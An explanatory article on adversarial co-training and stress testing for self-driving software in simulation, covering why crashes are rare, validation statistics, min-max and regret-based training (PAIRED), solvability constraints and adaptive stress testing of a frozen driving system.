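# Adversarial co-training for autonomous driving: learned adversaries that generate rare crash scenarios in simulation

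## Why crashes are too rare to find by driving at random

Adversarial co-training is a way to make self-driving software safer by training it in a simulator against a second program, the adversary. The adversary controls the traffic or conditions around the car and earns a reward when the car crashes. Engineers train the driving program on the situations the adversary produces, update the adversary against the improved driver, and repeat. They use an adversary because crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, both on the road and in simulation. A reasonably good driving system can complete millions of short simulated runs without a collision, so its faults can go undetected and unfixed.

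Researchers call the car under test or in training the ego vehicle, and every other simulated vehicle a background vehicle. On a road with two lanes running the same way, the ego vehicle might be in the right lane at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph). A background vehicle overtakes on the left and moves into the space ahead, a manoeuvre traffic engineers call a cut-in. This is nearly always harmless. For a crash to happen, the gap has to be short and the background vehicle has to brake hard straight afterwards. If both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard to a standstill, the ego vehicle needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its own brakes act, which is 15 metres for a delay of half a second. With only 10 metres, it hits the car in front unless it can swerve, and a third car in the left lane prevents that. If, for illustration, a short gap, hard braking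 and a blocked left lane each occurred independently in one run out of 200, all three would coincide in one run out of eight million.

### How a simulated driver learns

The ego vehicle's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to what it does. Engineers can train a policy through trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step the policy receives a state, here the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, and picks an action, here an acceleration or a lane change. The simulator then moves everything forward by a fraction of a second and returns a numerical reward. The policy might receive a small reward for each metre of progress and a large penalty for a collision. After a batch of runs, called episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by above-average reward become more probable. An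 adversary can learn in the same way, by controlling the background vehicle and receiving a reward when the ego vehicle crashes.

Trial and error needs a closed-loop simulation, in which the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. If the ego vehicle brakes for the cut-in, the gap has to widen. The other cars in such a simulation may or may not react to the ego vehicle. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), a benchmark for planning software, the background vehicles follow a learned model and respond to the ego vehicle ten times a second. Log replay is simpler, because the background vehicles repeat trajectories recorded in real traffic, whatever the ego vehicle does. The trajectories are genuine, and the recorded human driver gives the learned driver an example to copy. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains its driver this way, with a reward that depends on the distance from the human's path. That reward would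 not make sense if the other cars reacted, because the human was responding to traffic that would no longer be there. However, the models behind reactive traffic may be unstable or unrealistic, as *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that also replays real trajectories, points out.

Still, replay quickly becomes unrealistic once the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path, as Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) warned in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*. To measure the effect, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, rebuilt real driving recordings as simulated scenes and ran four driving systems through them, once with replayed traffic and once with cars that brake for an obstacle. Under replay, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car drove into the back of the ego vehicle, which was not at fault. Reactive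 traffic cut these not-at-fault collisions from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes, while collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault did not change significantly (113 under replay, 139 with reactive traffic).

So a high crash count can result largely from how the simulator works. An adversary that controlled one car among replayed ones and was rewarded for any collision could easily exploit this by making the ego vehicle slow down in front of a recorded car, which cannot brake in response. Reactive traffic prevents this, although Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive cars behave like real drivers.

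### Counting crashes

Vehicles rarely crash in normal traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated a two-lane highway with background vehicles modelled on real driving data. Their ego vehicle crashed with probability $p = 1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per 400-metre run, so it would take an average of $1/p$, or about 6.3 million runs (2.5 million kilometres), to see one crash.

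One crash says little about the rate, though. After $n$ runs the natural estimate of $p$ is the number of crashes divided by $n$. The standard error of that estimate is about $\sqrt{p/n}$, and a 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side. A tester who wants the interval to reach no further than 30% of $p$ in each direction has to solve

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} = 0.3\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{1.645^2}{0.3^2 \, p} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{8}.$$

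The number of runs $n$ times the crash rate $p$ is about 30, so the tester needs enough runs to produce about thirty crashes. If the crash rate halves, the number of runs doubles. A precision of 10% instead of 30% requires nine times as many runs.

At 30 metres per second, $1.9 \times 10^8$ runs amount to about 80 years of continuous driving. A simple traffic simulator can handle that many, and Feng and colleagues ran more than 200 million episodes as a baseline. But those episodes produced only one estimate, for one stretch of road and one version of the driving software, in a simulator that tracks positions and speeds. Rendering camera images at every step as well would require far more computation.

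*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, examined whether test driving on real roads could demonstrate that autonomous vehicles are safe. Its benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The required distance is shortest if the cars never kill anyone. If the chance of a death in any one mile is $F$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. At the benchmark rate, this falls to 5% after about 275 million miles, so driving that far without a death would show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

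Once deaths do occur, the tester needs enough of them to estimate the death rate. For an estimate within 20% at 95% confidence, Kalra and Paddock need $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. Injuries and crashes are more common, so they require proportionally fewer miles. The mileage in the last row of their results, below, also gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

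| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

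Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reported 271 million driverless miles by September 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). That exceeds every entry in the injury and crash columns, but it is only about a fortieth of the distance needed to establish a 20% lower death rate. A larger reduction would take fewer miles to establish. This mileage also accumulates only after the cars are on the road, so it can't help an engineer decide whether a new software change is safe to release.

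Kalra and Paddock assume the tester knows nothing about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody develops a vehicle without abundant precautions, and that the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. That seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem with test driving. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and the answer now depends heavily on how much confidence the tester started with.

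### Why rarity defeats learning too

With enough computing power, it might be possible to measure how often crashes happen by driving at random, but learning from them is harder. Suppose the training algorithm updates its network after every batch of 10,000 runs on the two-lane highway. At the crash probability above, only about one batch in 630 contains a crash. An adversary whose reward is zero unless the ego vehicle crashes learns nothing from the other batches, because no action did better than any other. A driver that also gets small rewards for progress does get updates from those batches, but they reflect which runs happened to go slightly faster, and this noise makes it harder to learn from the occasional crash.

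Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, express this mathematically. A training algorithm estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's weights, by averaging one contribution per sample. They divide the samples into normal ones, whose contributions average out to zero, and critical ones, which make up a small share $\rho$ of the total. Setting the normal contributions to zero removes their noise without changing the expected gradient. If contributions are typically as large in normal samples as in critical ones, the variance of the full estimate is at least $1/\rho$ times that of the estimate that uses critical samples alone, or at least a million times if one sample in a million is critical.

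The condition about size is an idealisation. Liu and Feng argue that it holds approximately at the start of training, when the weights are still random, so the theorem mainly explains why learning fails to get started. Consistent with this, when Feng and colleagues gave an adversary a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise and trained it on all the data, it was stuck from the start. Training the driver also gets harder as it improves, because each improvement makes critical events rarer.

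Keeping only the crashes would not solve the problem, because the algorithm also needs near misses. Liu and Feng (2022) explained in the preprint of the same article that the gradient has to reflect the rewards for escaping as well as the penalties for crashing. Even in a run that ends in a crash, most of the data come from steady driving, which provides no information about collisions. In the cut-in, the useful data begin when the background vehicle starts to move over, whether or not the ego vehicle brakes in time.

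### What an adversary controls, and what it is for

An adversary makes the dangerous coincidence happen on purpose. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls anything the adversary can change a disturbance. The simulator takes a sequence of disturbances $x$ and produces a trajectory $f(x)$, which records where everything went. The run is a failure if the trajectory violates a safety property $\psi$, such as "no collision". The adversary only needs to observe what happens in the simulation, not how the driving software works inside.

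The most obvious disturbances are the movements of other road users, such as when a background vehicle cuts in, how hard it then brakes, and whether a pedestrian steps off the kerb. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) calls adversarial methods the dominant approach to generating dangerous scenarios, and includes among them methods that directly alter the state of the environment or its dynamics. The adversary may also set the initial layout, such as the opening gap and speeds. Zhong and colleagues list other things a tester can vary, including road curvature and friction, traffic signs, construction sites, weather and lighting. *AgentDrive* (2026), a dataset of generated scenarios, includes hailstorms, glare from a low sun and brake failure. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* also counts noise in the car's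 sensors as a disturbance.

Some of the adversary's choices are a handful of numbers fixed at the start of a run, and a fairly simple search can cover them. Manoeuvres are harder to search because the adversary chooses again at every step. In Feng and colleagues' set-up, each background vehicle has 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, so one car has $33^{100}$ possible sequences over ten seconds, or roughly $10^{152}$. That is far too many to try at random, so the search needs a measure of how close it is getting to a crash. According to Corso and colleagues, a common choice is the miss distance, the closest that two vehicles came to each other. A cut-in that missed by one metre then counts as progress over one that missed by ten, even though neither caused a crash.

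People use adversaries for different purposes, and a result that serves one may be worthless for another. The simplest purpose is falsification, which means finding any failure, that is, any $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$. An engineer can replay and study the resulting crash, but it does not show how often such crashes happen, and it may depend on a manoeuvre that no human would make. A stricter search looks for the most likely failure, the crash-causing $x$ with the highest probability $p(x)$ in ordinary traffic. The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* calls the balance between exposing failures and staying plausible the central challenge of the field.

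Estimating how often the system fails is a different job. The target is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\notin\psi\}\right],$$

the average, over disturbances as they occur in ordinary traffic, of a quantity that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If an adversary causes a crash in every 300th run, the crash rate on the road is obviously not one in 300. The tester has to know how much more often the adversary produces each sequence of manoeuvres than ordinary drivers do, and to scale the result down accordingly. A crash from a sequence that the adversary made a thousand times more frequent counts as a thousandth of a crash. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and it is useless if the ordinary probabilities are wrong.

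In training, the driver learns from the crashes and near misses. The ego vehicle can meet more bad cut-ins in an afternoon than ordinary simulated traffic would produce in millions of runs. Exact frequencies matter less here, but Liu and Feng warn that a system may become too cautious if it overestimates how often other road users behave dangerously. A driver trained on hostile cut-ins could well learn to drive slowly and leave far too large a gap. A fixed set of crashes also becomes less useful as the driver learns to survive them, because its remaining faults lie elsewhere. The adversary then has to be retrained, which makes the process a min-max game in which the driver tries to minimise the same quantity that the adversary tries to maximise.

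## What theory says about training a driver against an adversary

The min-max game between driver and adversary has a compact mathematical form. Let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be the ego vehicle's expected return, the total reward it collects in an average episode, when it drives by policy $\pi$ and the adversary acts by policy $\nu$. Co-training looks for the driver that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\,J(\pi,\nu).$$

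For each driving policy, the inner minimum selects the adversary that lowers its reward most. The outer maximum selects the policy that earns the most reward against its own worst adversary. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective for a driver whose adversary alters the path of a nearby background vehicle. The game is zero-sum because the adversary gains whatever reward the driver loses.

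Solving this directly would mean training a new adversary to perfection for every candidate driver, which requires too much computation with neural networks. In practice, training alternates between the driver and the adversary.

### Alternating updates

The standard procedure comes from robotics. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, wanted policies that would survive a simulator with slightly wrong masses and friction. Extra friction acts like an extra force at the point of contact, so they reasoned that a policy able to withstand hostile pushes should also withstand such errors. Their algorithm, in the terms used here, runs as follows:

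1. Give the driver's and the adversary's networks random weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both sides act at every time step, and update the driver to increase its return. Repeat this a set number of times.
3. Freeze the driver. Run new episodes and update the adversary, whose reward at each step is the driver's reward with the sign reversed. Repeat this a set number of times too.
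4. Return to step 2.

Within each step, the learner faces a fixed opponent, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will work. The adversary has to keep learning because, as Pinto and colleagues point out, a driver can overfit to one that never changes. If the adversary always brakes two seconds after cutting in, the driver may learn to brake two seconds after every cut-in.

Pinto and colleagues tested this on five simulated machines, including a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversary pushed on chosen points, such as the walker's feet. For each task, they trained 50 policies with an adversary and 50 without, using different random starts. On the four harder tasks, the adversarially trained policies scored higher on average, even when tested without an adversary. The best policies from the two groups differed less. Adversarial training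 raised the top score from 5,418 to 5,854 for the walker and from 5,093 to 5,444 for a running "half-cheetah", but lowered it slightly for the hopper and a swimming robot, so the benefit for those two came mainly from fewer bad training runs. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when the machine's mass or the friction of the ground was changed.

The experimenters had to limit the adversary's strength by hand. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the other agent from completing its task.

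### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Suppose training ends at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ from which neither side can gain by changing alone. In a zero-sum game this means that, for every driver $\pi$ and every adversary $\nu$,

$$J(\pi^*,\nu)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*,\nu^*)\;\ge\;J(\pi,\nu^*).$$

The left-hand inequality is attractive for safety because it means the driver's expected return stays at or above $J(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ whatever the adversary does. This holds even for attacks that never came up in training, provided the adversary could have chosen them. The right-hand inequality implies that no other policy has a better worst case.

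Taking turns may never get there, though. So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a very small game. The driver picks a number $a$ between −1 and 1, the adversary picks $b$ in the same range, and the driver's return is $ab$. For a driving version, let $b$ be the side from which a background vehicle squeezes in, positive for the left, and let $a$ be how far the ego vehicle shifts to the right. The equilibrium is $a=b=0$. Gradient updates with a small step size $\eta$ are

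$$a \leftarrow a+\eta b, \qquad b \leftarrow b-\eta a.$$

When the adversary squeezes the ego vehicle from the left, the ego vehicle learns to shift right. The adversary then does better by attacking from the right, so the ego vehicle drifts back to the left, and the adversary switches sides again. If both update simultaneously with step size $\eta$, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ per step until they reach the limits of the range. If they take turns updating, they circle the equilibrium. The average of their positions over time converges to the equilibrium at zero, but this is little help with neural networks, because averaging the weights of a network that keeps left and one that keeps right need not produce a network that keeps to the middle.

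Cycling is closely related to overfitting. At any moment the driver has trained mostly against the latest adversary, and may have forgotten how to handle the one before. An obvious remedy is to keep the old opponents. So and colleagues store each worst case they find and train the driver on the whole store. In round $t$ they adjust its policy $\pi$ to raise the average return

$$\frac{J(\pi,x_1)+J(\pi,x_2)+\dots+J(\pi,x_t)}{t},$$

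where $x_i$ is the scenario that was worst for the driver in round $i$. Each new attack thus changes the training data less than the last one did. When So and colleagues removed the store, training became unstable. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, go further and keep a population of policies on both sides. They repeatedly compute an equilibrium of the game restricted to that population and train new policies against it.

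These methods have convergence proofs for well-behaved games. The proof behind So and colleagues' update assumes that the return is concave in the driver's choices and convex in the adversary's, and that training finds the exact worst case in each round. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and So and colleagues describe a proof for their own method as an open challenge. The equilibrium guarantee therefore describes what successful training would deliver, and engineers still have to test whether a particular run delivered it.

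*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that driving is not a zero-sum game, because a driver has to balance safety against speed and comfort, while a realistic adversary should care only about causing failures. A zero-sum adversary can earn reward just by delaying the car. Wei and colleagues reward their adversary only for safety-critical failures and limit how many times it may act per episode, while the driver still earns reward for speed. This probably directs the adversary's effort better, but the inequalities above no longer apply. When the adversary isn't trained to minimize the driver's return, an equilibrium doesn't guarantee the driver a minimum return.

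### Two drivers and three scenarios

Even in a zero-sum game with perfect training, the worst-case objective can fail completely. Suppose the adversary chooses among normal traffic, a hard cut-in, and an unavoidable crash, such as a lorry breaking through the central barrier a few metres ahead. The driver chooses between a cautious policy that keeps long gaps and a fast one that doesn't. The returns below are invented, with 1 for a quick and safe trip and −1 for a crash.

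| Policy | Normal traffic | Cut-in | Unavoidable crash | Worst of all three | Worst of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.7 | −1 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Fast | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the adversary may use the unavoidable crash, both policies have a worst case of −1 and score equally under the objective. The driver also learns nothing, because every action leads to −1 and the gradient is zero. In an example from So and colleagues, the adversary picks an extreme snowstorm and a high starting speed, so the car is bound to lose its grip. A driver trained only on such episodes never learns to drive in good weather.

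Without the unavoidable crash, the cautious policy scores higher, at 0.7 compared with −1. The cautious policy and the cut-in also form an equilibrium, because neither the driver nor the adversary can do better by changing strategy alone.

In practice, training against an adversary can produce an agent that performs worse than an untrained one. Lanier and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent searches for a hidden goal on a platform surrounded by lava. The agent loses 1 point for each step it takes without finding the goal, for up to 20 steps. Stepping into lava loses it 15 points and ends the episode. A worst-case adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time, so the agent learned to jump straight in, losing 15 points instead of the 20 it would lose by searching. This was the best policy when the goal was unreachable, but it was disastrous whenever the goal was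 on the platform.

### Ruling out impossible scenarios

The direct remedy is to forbid the adversary from using scenarios that nobody could survive. Write $J(\pi,x)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in a particular scenario $x$. Mei and colleagues allow the adversary to produce $x$ only if

$$\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',x)\;\ge\;\delta,$$

that is, if at least one policy, out of all possible ones, would achieve a return of at least $\delta$. Such a scenario is solvable. Lanier and colleagues use the same definition but turn the ban into a large penalty, which the adversary pays whenever it proposes an unsolvable scenario. In the lava world this gave the agent the best worst-case score on goals it could actually reach, ahead of plain worst-case training, training on random scenarios and a regret-based method.

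The threshold $\delta$ can change which driver training favours. In the driving example, $\delta=0$ removes the unavoidable crash and leaves the cut-in, so the cautious driver wins. The best possible return in the cut-in is 0.7, so with $\delta=0.75$ it would count as unsolvable too. Only normal traffic would remain, and training would favour the fast driver. Lanier and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the lowest return that an ideal agent would get in real use, which requires some idea of how bad real conditions get.

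So and colleagues avoid setting a return threshold by asking only for safety. They look for the largest set of scenarios for which a policy exists that is safe in every one:

$$\max_{X'\subseteq X}|X'| \quad\text{such that some policy avoids failure for every } x\in X'.$$

Here $X$ contains every scenario the adversary could choose. In simple cases we can work out by hand whether a scenario is solvable. Suppose the ego vehicle is closing at 15 metres per second on a car 20 metres ahead that holds a steady speed, with no room to swerve. The best possible policy is to brake as hard as the road allows. Ignoring reaction time, braking uses up $v^2/2a$ metres of the gap, where $v$ is the closing speed and $a$ the deceleration. That is 14 metres on a dry road with $a=8$ metres per second squared, so the scenario is solvable, but 56 metres on snow with $a=2$, so no policy could avoid the crash.

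When several cars react to one another, nobody knows the best possible policy, so a crash may only mean that the driver wasn't good enough. A single safe run, however, proves that a scenario is solvable, provided the simulator is deterministic. For this reason, So and colleagues train a classifier that treats safe runs as reliable evidence and crashes as doubtful. They also keep sending the driver back to unsolved scenarios, in case some turn out to be solvable. Their method covered over 50% more of the difficult starting conditions than the best existing one. In a simple driving task, it learned to overtake through a tight gap, a rare manoeuvre that a rival method failed to learn. If traffic behaves randomly, though, safe runs are weaker evidence, because the driver may have been lucky.

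Other researchers use a stand-in driver to judge whether a scenario is solvable. In their training system, AlignADV, Mei and colleagues call a scenario solvable if a rule-based expert that knows the other vehicles' future movements gets through it safely. This test can reject a scenario that a better driver would have survived, and it can accept one that the expert survived only because it knew what was coming.

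### Rewarding the adversary with regret

A different remedy changes what the adversary is paid for. The regret of policy $\pi$ in scenario $x$ is the gap between its return and the best anyone could have achieved there:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,x)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',x)-J(\pi,x).$$

In the example, the best available returns are 1 in normal traffic, 0.7 in the cut-in and −1 in the unavoidable crash. Subtracting each policy's return gives:

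| Policy | Normal traffic | Cut-in | Unavoidable crash | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fast | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

The adversary now gets no reward for the unavoidable crash, whichever driver it faces, and nobody had to set a threshold to exclude that crash. The cautious policy has the smaller maximum regret.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turned this into a training method called PAIRED. Since nobody knows the best possible return, they estimate it with a second learner, the antagonist. In each round the adversary builds a scenario, and the driver (which they call the protagonist) and the antagonist each attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the driver's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn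 to increase it, and the driver learns to reduce it. If a scenario is impossible, both learners fail and the adversary scores zero. If the reward favours quick solutions, the adversary scores highest with the easiest scenario that the antagonist can solve and the driver cannot, so the difficulty should rise gradually as the driver improves.

Dennis and colleagues proved that any policy that minimises the maximum regret succeeds wherever success is possible, provided two conditions hold. At least one policy must be able to do this, and every return must be clearly either a success or a failure, with the gap between the two groups wider than the spread within either. They proved separately that PAIRED's driver minimises the maximum regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly play their best response. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised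 Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) relies on essentially the same guarantee for more recent methods.

The PAIRED experiments used mazes and a hopping robot. In the mazes, the adversary placed the start, the goal and up to 50 blocks, and the trained agents were then tested on hand-designed layouts they had never seen. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a worst-case adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. Once the worst-case adversary reached full strength, the hopping robot's reward fell to zero, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

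In the small driving example, the worst-case version of the game settled, but the regret version cycles. Against a cautious driver, the cut-in produces no regret, so the adversary switches to normal traffic, where caution lowers the driver's return by 0.2. If the driver responds by driving fast, the adversary goes back to the cut-in. The equilibrium is a mixture in which the adversary chooses normal traffic 89% of the time and the driver drives fast in about 11% of episodes. This mixed driver's maximum regret is 0.18, slightly better than the cautious driver's 0.2, but it crashes in one cut-in out of nine or ten. The theorem rules out this result only by assuming that every policy's return counts clearly as success or failure, which excludes a driver that crashes some of the time. A heavier crash penalty reduces the problem. If the penalty were −100 instead of −1, the driver would drive fast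 in only 0.2% of episodes. Lanier and colleagues make a related objection, that regret selects the scenarios where better behaviour would improve the return most, and these need not be the hardest solvable ones.

The second concerns scenarios in which the driver can't see everything. A parked van may or may not hide a pedestrian. Regret compares the driver with the best policy for each case separately, so when nobody is there, it compares the driver with one that goes past at full speed. A sensible driver slows down either way, so it always has some regret that training can't remove. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that once the driver has learned enough that no scenario gives it more regret than this unavoidable amount, the adversary samples only scenarios of this kind. Learning then stagnates, although the driver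 could still improve in other scenarios. They propose a refined objective under which learning continues.

### Estimating the best possible return

PAIRED's results depend on how good the antagonist is. If neither the driver nor the antagonist can handle a difficult cut-in, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary earns no reward for proposing it, even if it is solvable. Dennis and colleagues proved that at any equilibrium the driver does at least as well as the antagonist in every scenario, even if the adversary and the antagonist fail to coordinate, but this ensures good driving only if the antagonist drives well.

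Training is hard to start for the same reason. When Dennis and colleagues gave the adversary a different way of placing blocks, the average length of the paths that agents learned to solve fell from about 15 steps to about 2. They suspect that a random adversary placing blocks this way produced mostly impossible mazes, in which both learners failed and regret provided no signal. Regret is also a noisy training signal because it depends on how well the other learner happened to do.

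Later work has eased some of these problems. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED performs comparably to methods that replay useful scenarios on mazes, a walking robot and a car-racing game. This required several fixes, including a bonus for varied behaviour for the adversary and both learners. Other methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the driver's own prediction errors. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting what the environment will do next, but its bound on the remaining error still contains a constant that this correction doesn't reduce. So and colleagues compared four regret-based methods, including PAIRED, on a hopping task with one small, difficult region. None concentrated training there effectively, which the researchers attribute largely to large errors in the regret estimates.

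### Worst case or average

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average return, and the example shows how differently that can come out. Suppose cut-ins make up a fraction $q$ of episodes, the rest are normal traffic, and a crash scores $-c$. (Unavoidable crashes cost both drivers the same, so they don't affect the comparison.) The cautious driver averages $0.8-0.1q$ and the fast driver $1-q-cq$. The fast driver therefore comes out ahead whenever

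$$q<\frac{0.2}{0.9+c}.$$

With $c=1$, the fast driver scores higher on average unless cut-ins make up more than 10.5% of episodes. The regret equilibrium has the same share of cut-ins, because the adversary chooses the mixture at which the two policies tie. With $c=100$, the threshold falls to about one episode in 500. If a dangerous cut-in occurs in one run in eight million, as in the earlier illustration, the penalty has to exceed 1.6 million for the cautious driver to score higher on average.

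The worst-case objective ignores both $q$ and $c$. It ranks the cautious driver higher however rare cut-ins are and however minor a crash would be. This helps a designer who doesn't know $q$ or can't settle on $c$, but it can reject a much better policy to avoid a tiny loss. Dennis and colleagues give a two-scenario example in which one policy scores 0 in both, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The worst-case rule picks the first policy. In driving terms, it would pick a car that stays parked. In their example against averaging, which has five scenarios, one policy scores 75 in all of them, and five others each score 0 in a different scenario and 100 in the other four. Whatever the probabilities of the scenarios, at least one of those five averages 80 or more, so averaging ranks a policy that fails in one scenario above one that never fails. Minimising the maximum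 regret picks the better policy in both examples.

Most driving researchers compromise by training on both ordinary and adversarial episodes. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) mix the two and gradually make the adversarial episodes more frequent and more aggressive, so that the driver doesn't overfit to attacks and fail in normal traffic. No equilibrium result specifies what the proportions should be.

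### Beyond the adversary's reach

Every guarantee in this section covers only the scenarios in $X$. If the adversary controls other cars but not pedestrians, sun glare or a failing sensor, the driver may reach a perfect equilibrium and still be unable to respond safely when a child runs into the road. Lanier and colleagues note that this is a reason to give the adversary a wide range of options, but that a wide range lets in more impossible scenarios. It also lets in scenarios that are solvable but unrealistic. Nie and colleagues describe generated vehicles that spin in place or make turns no real car could make in order to hit the ego vehicle. Because a driver can learn to avoid such a vehicle, neither a solvability constraint nor a regret objective filters it out, but the extra caution the driver learns doesn't help on a real road.

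The guarantees also concern returns in the simulator. If a policy's simulated return in each scenario is within $\varepsilon$ of its return on the road, its worst-case return over $X$ is at most $\varepsilon$ lower on the road. None of these theorems gives the size of $\varepsilon$, and an adversary may well seek out the scenarios where it is largest. In the braking example, the simulator might assume a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared when the wet road allows only 5. The simulated car would then stop in 14 of its 20 metres, so the scenario would count as solved and the driver's regret would be zero. On the road the car would need 22.5 metres and would crash. The adversary of Pinto and colleagues could imitate this error by pushing the car forwards while it braked, if its force limit allowed. But their tests of changed mass and friction used the same physics simulator as the training,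 so they covered only errors in parameters that someone had already thought to vary.

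## Experiments that attack a finished driving system

An adversary's task is easier when the driving software has stopped learning. The frozen software acts as part of the simulator, so the adversary can train by ordinary reinforcement learning, without the cycling that can occur when both sides learn. The adversary also doesn't need access to the software's internals, so engineers can attack a system that someone else built.

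Each crash the adversary causes shows that the driver fails in at least one simulated situation, but not how often that situation comes up. A search that finds no crashes doesn't show that the driver is safe, either. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) contrasts such searches with formal verification, which checks a mathematical model of the system exhaustively. Verification can prove that the model contains no failures, but it struggles with large and complex systems. Searching works on much larger systems because it examines only a tiny part of what could happen, and for the same reason it generally can't prove that failures are absent.

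An oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment can cause a crash no driver could avoid, so Lee and colleagues search for the most likely crash rather than any crash.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for aircraft. They used it to look for near mid-air collisions involving ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. The same method works for cars. At each time step the adversary chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, and a model of ordinary behaviour gives that disturbance a probability $p(x_t)$. If the steps are independent, the problem is

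$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_n)\quad\text{such that the run ends in a crash.}$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a sum of rewards, so the product has to become a sum and the condition has to become a penalty. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, achieve this with a reward that has three cases. In simplified form, the reward at each step is

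$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if there is a crash,}\\ -\alpha-\beta d & \text{if time runs out without a crash,}\\ \log p(x_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run, and $\alpha$ is a large number, typically 10,000 or more. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a run that ends in a crash scores the logarithm of its probability. Suppose one crash requires a single 1-in-1,000 stumble and another requires five 1-in-10 changes of pace. Ignoring the ordinary steps, the first scores −6.9 and the second −11.5, so the adversary gets a higher score for the first, which is a hundred times more likely. A run without a crash loses $\alpha$, so even a very unlikely crash scores better. The distance term is optional and, like the miss distance, guides the adversary before it has caused any crashes.

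Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely crash also provides a bound, because every other crash is at most as likely. This bounds the probability of each individual crash but not the overall crash rate, since a thousand different crashes that are each half as likely would together be 500 times as likely. As they acknowledge, the search may also get stuck on a crash that is only the most likely of its kind, and then the bound on individual crashes fails too.

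The simulator only has to provide three functions. One resets the run, another advances it by one step and returns the probability of what happened and whether there was a crash, and the third checks whether the run is over. The adversary doesn't need to read the simulator's internal state, because it can supply the seeds for the random number generator. The seeds fix every chance event, so the same seeds always reproduce the same run.

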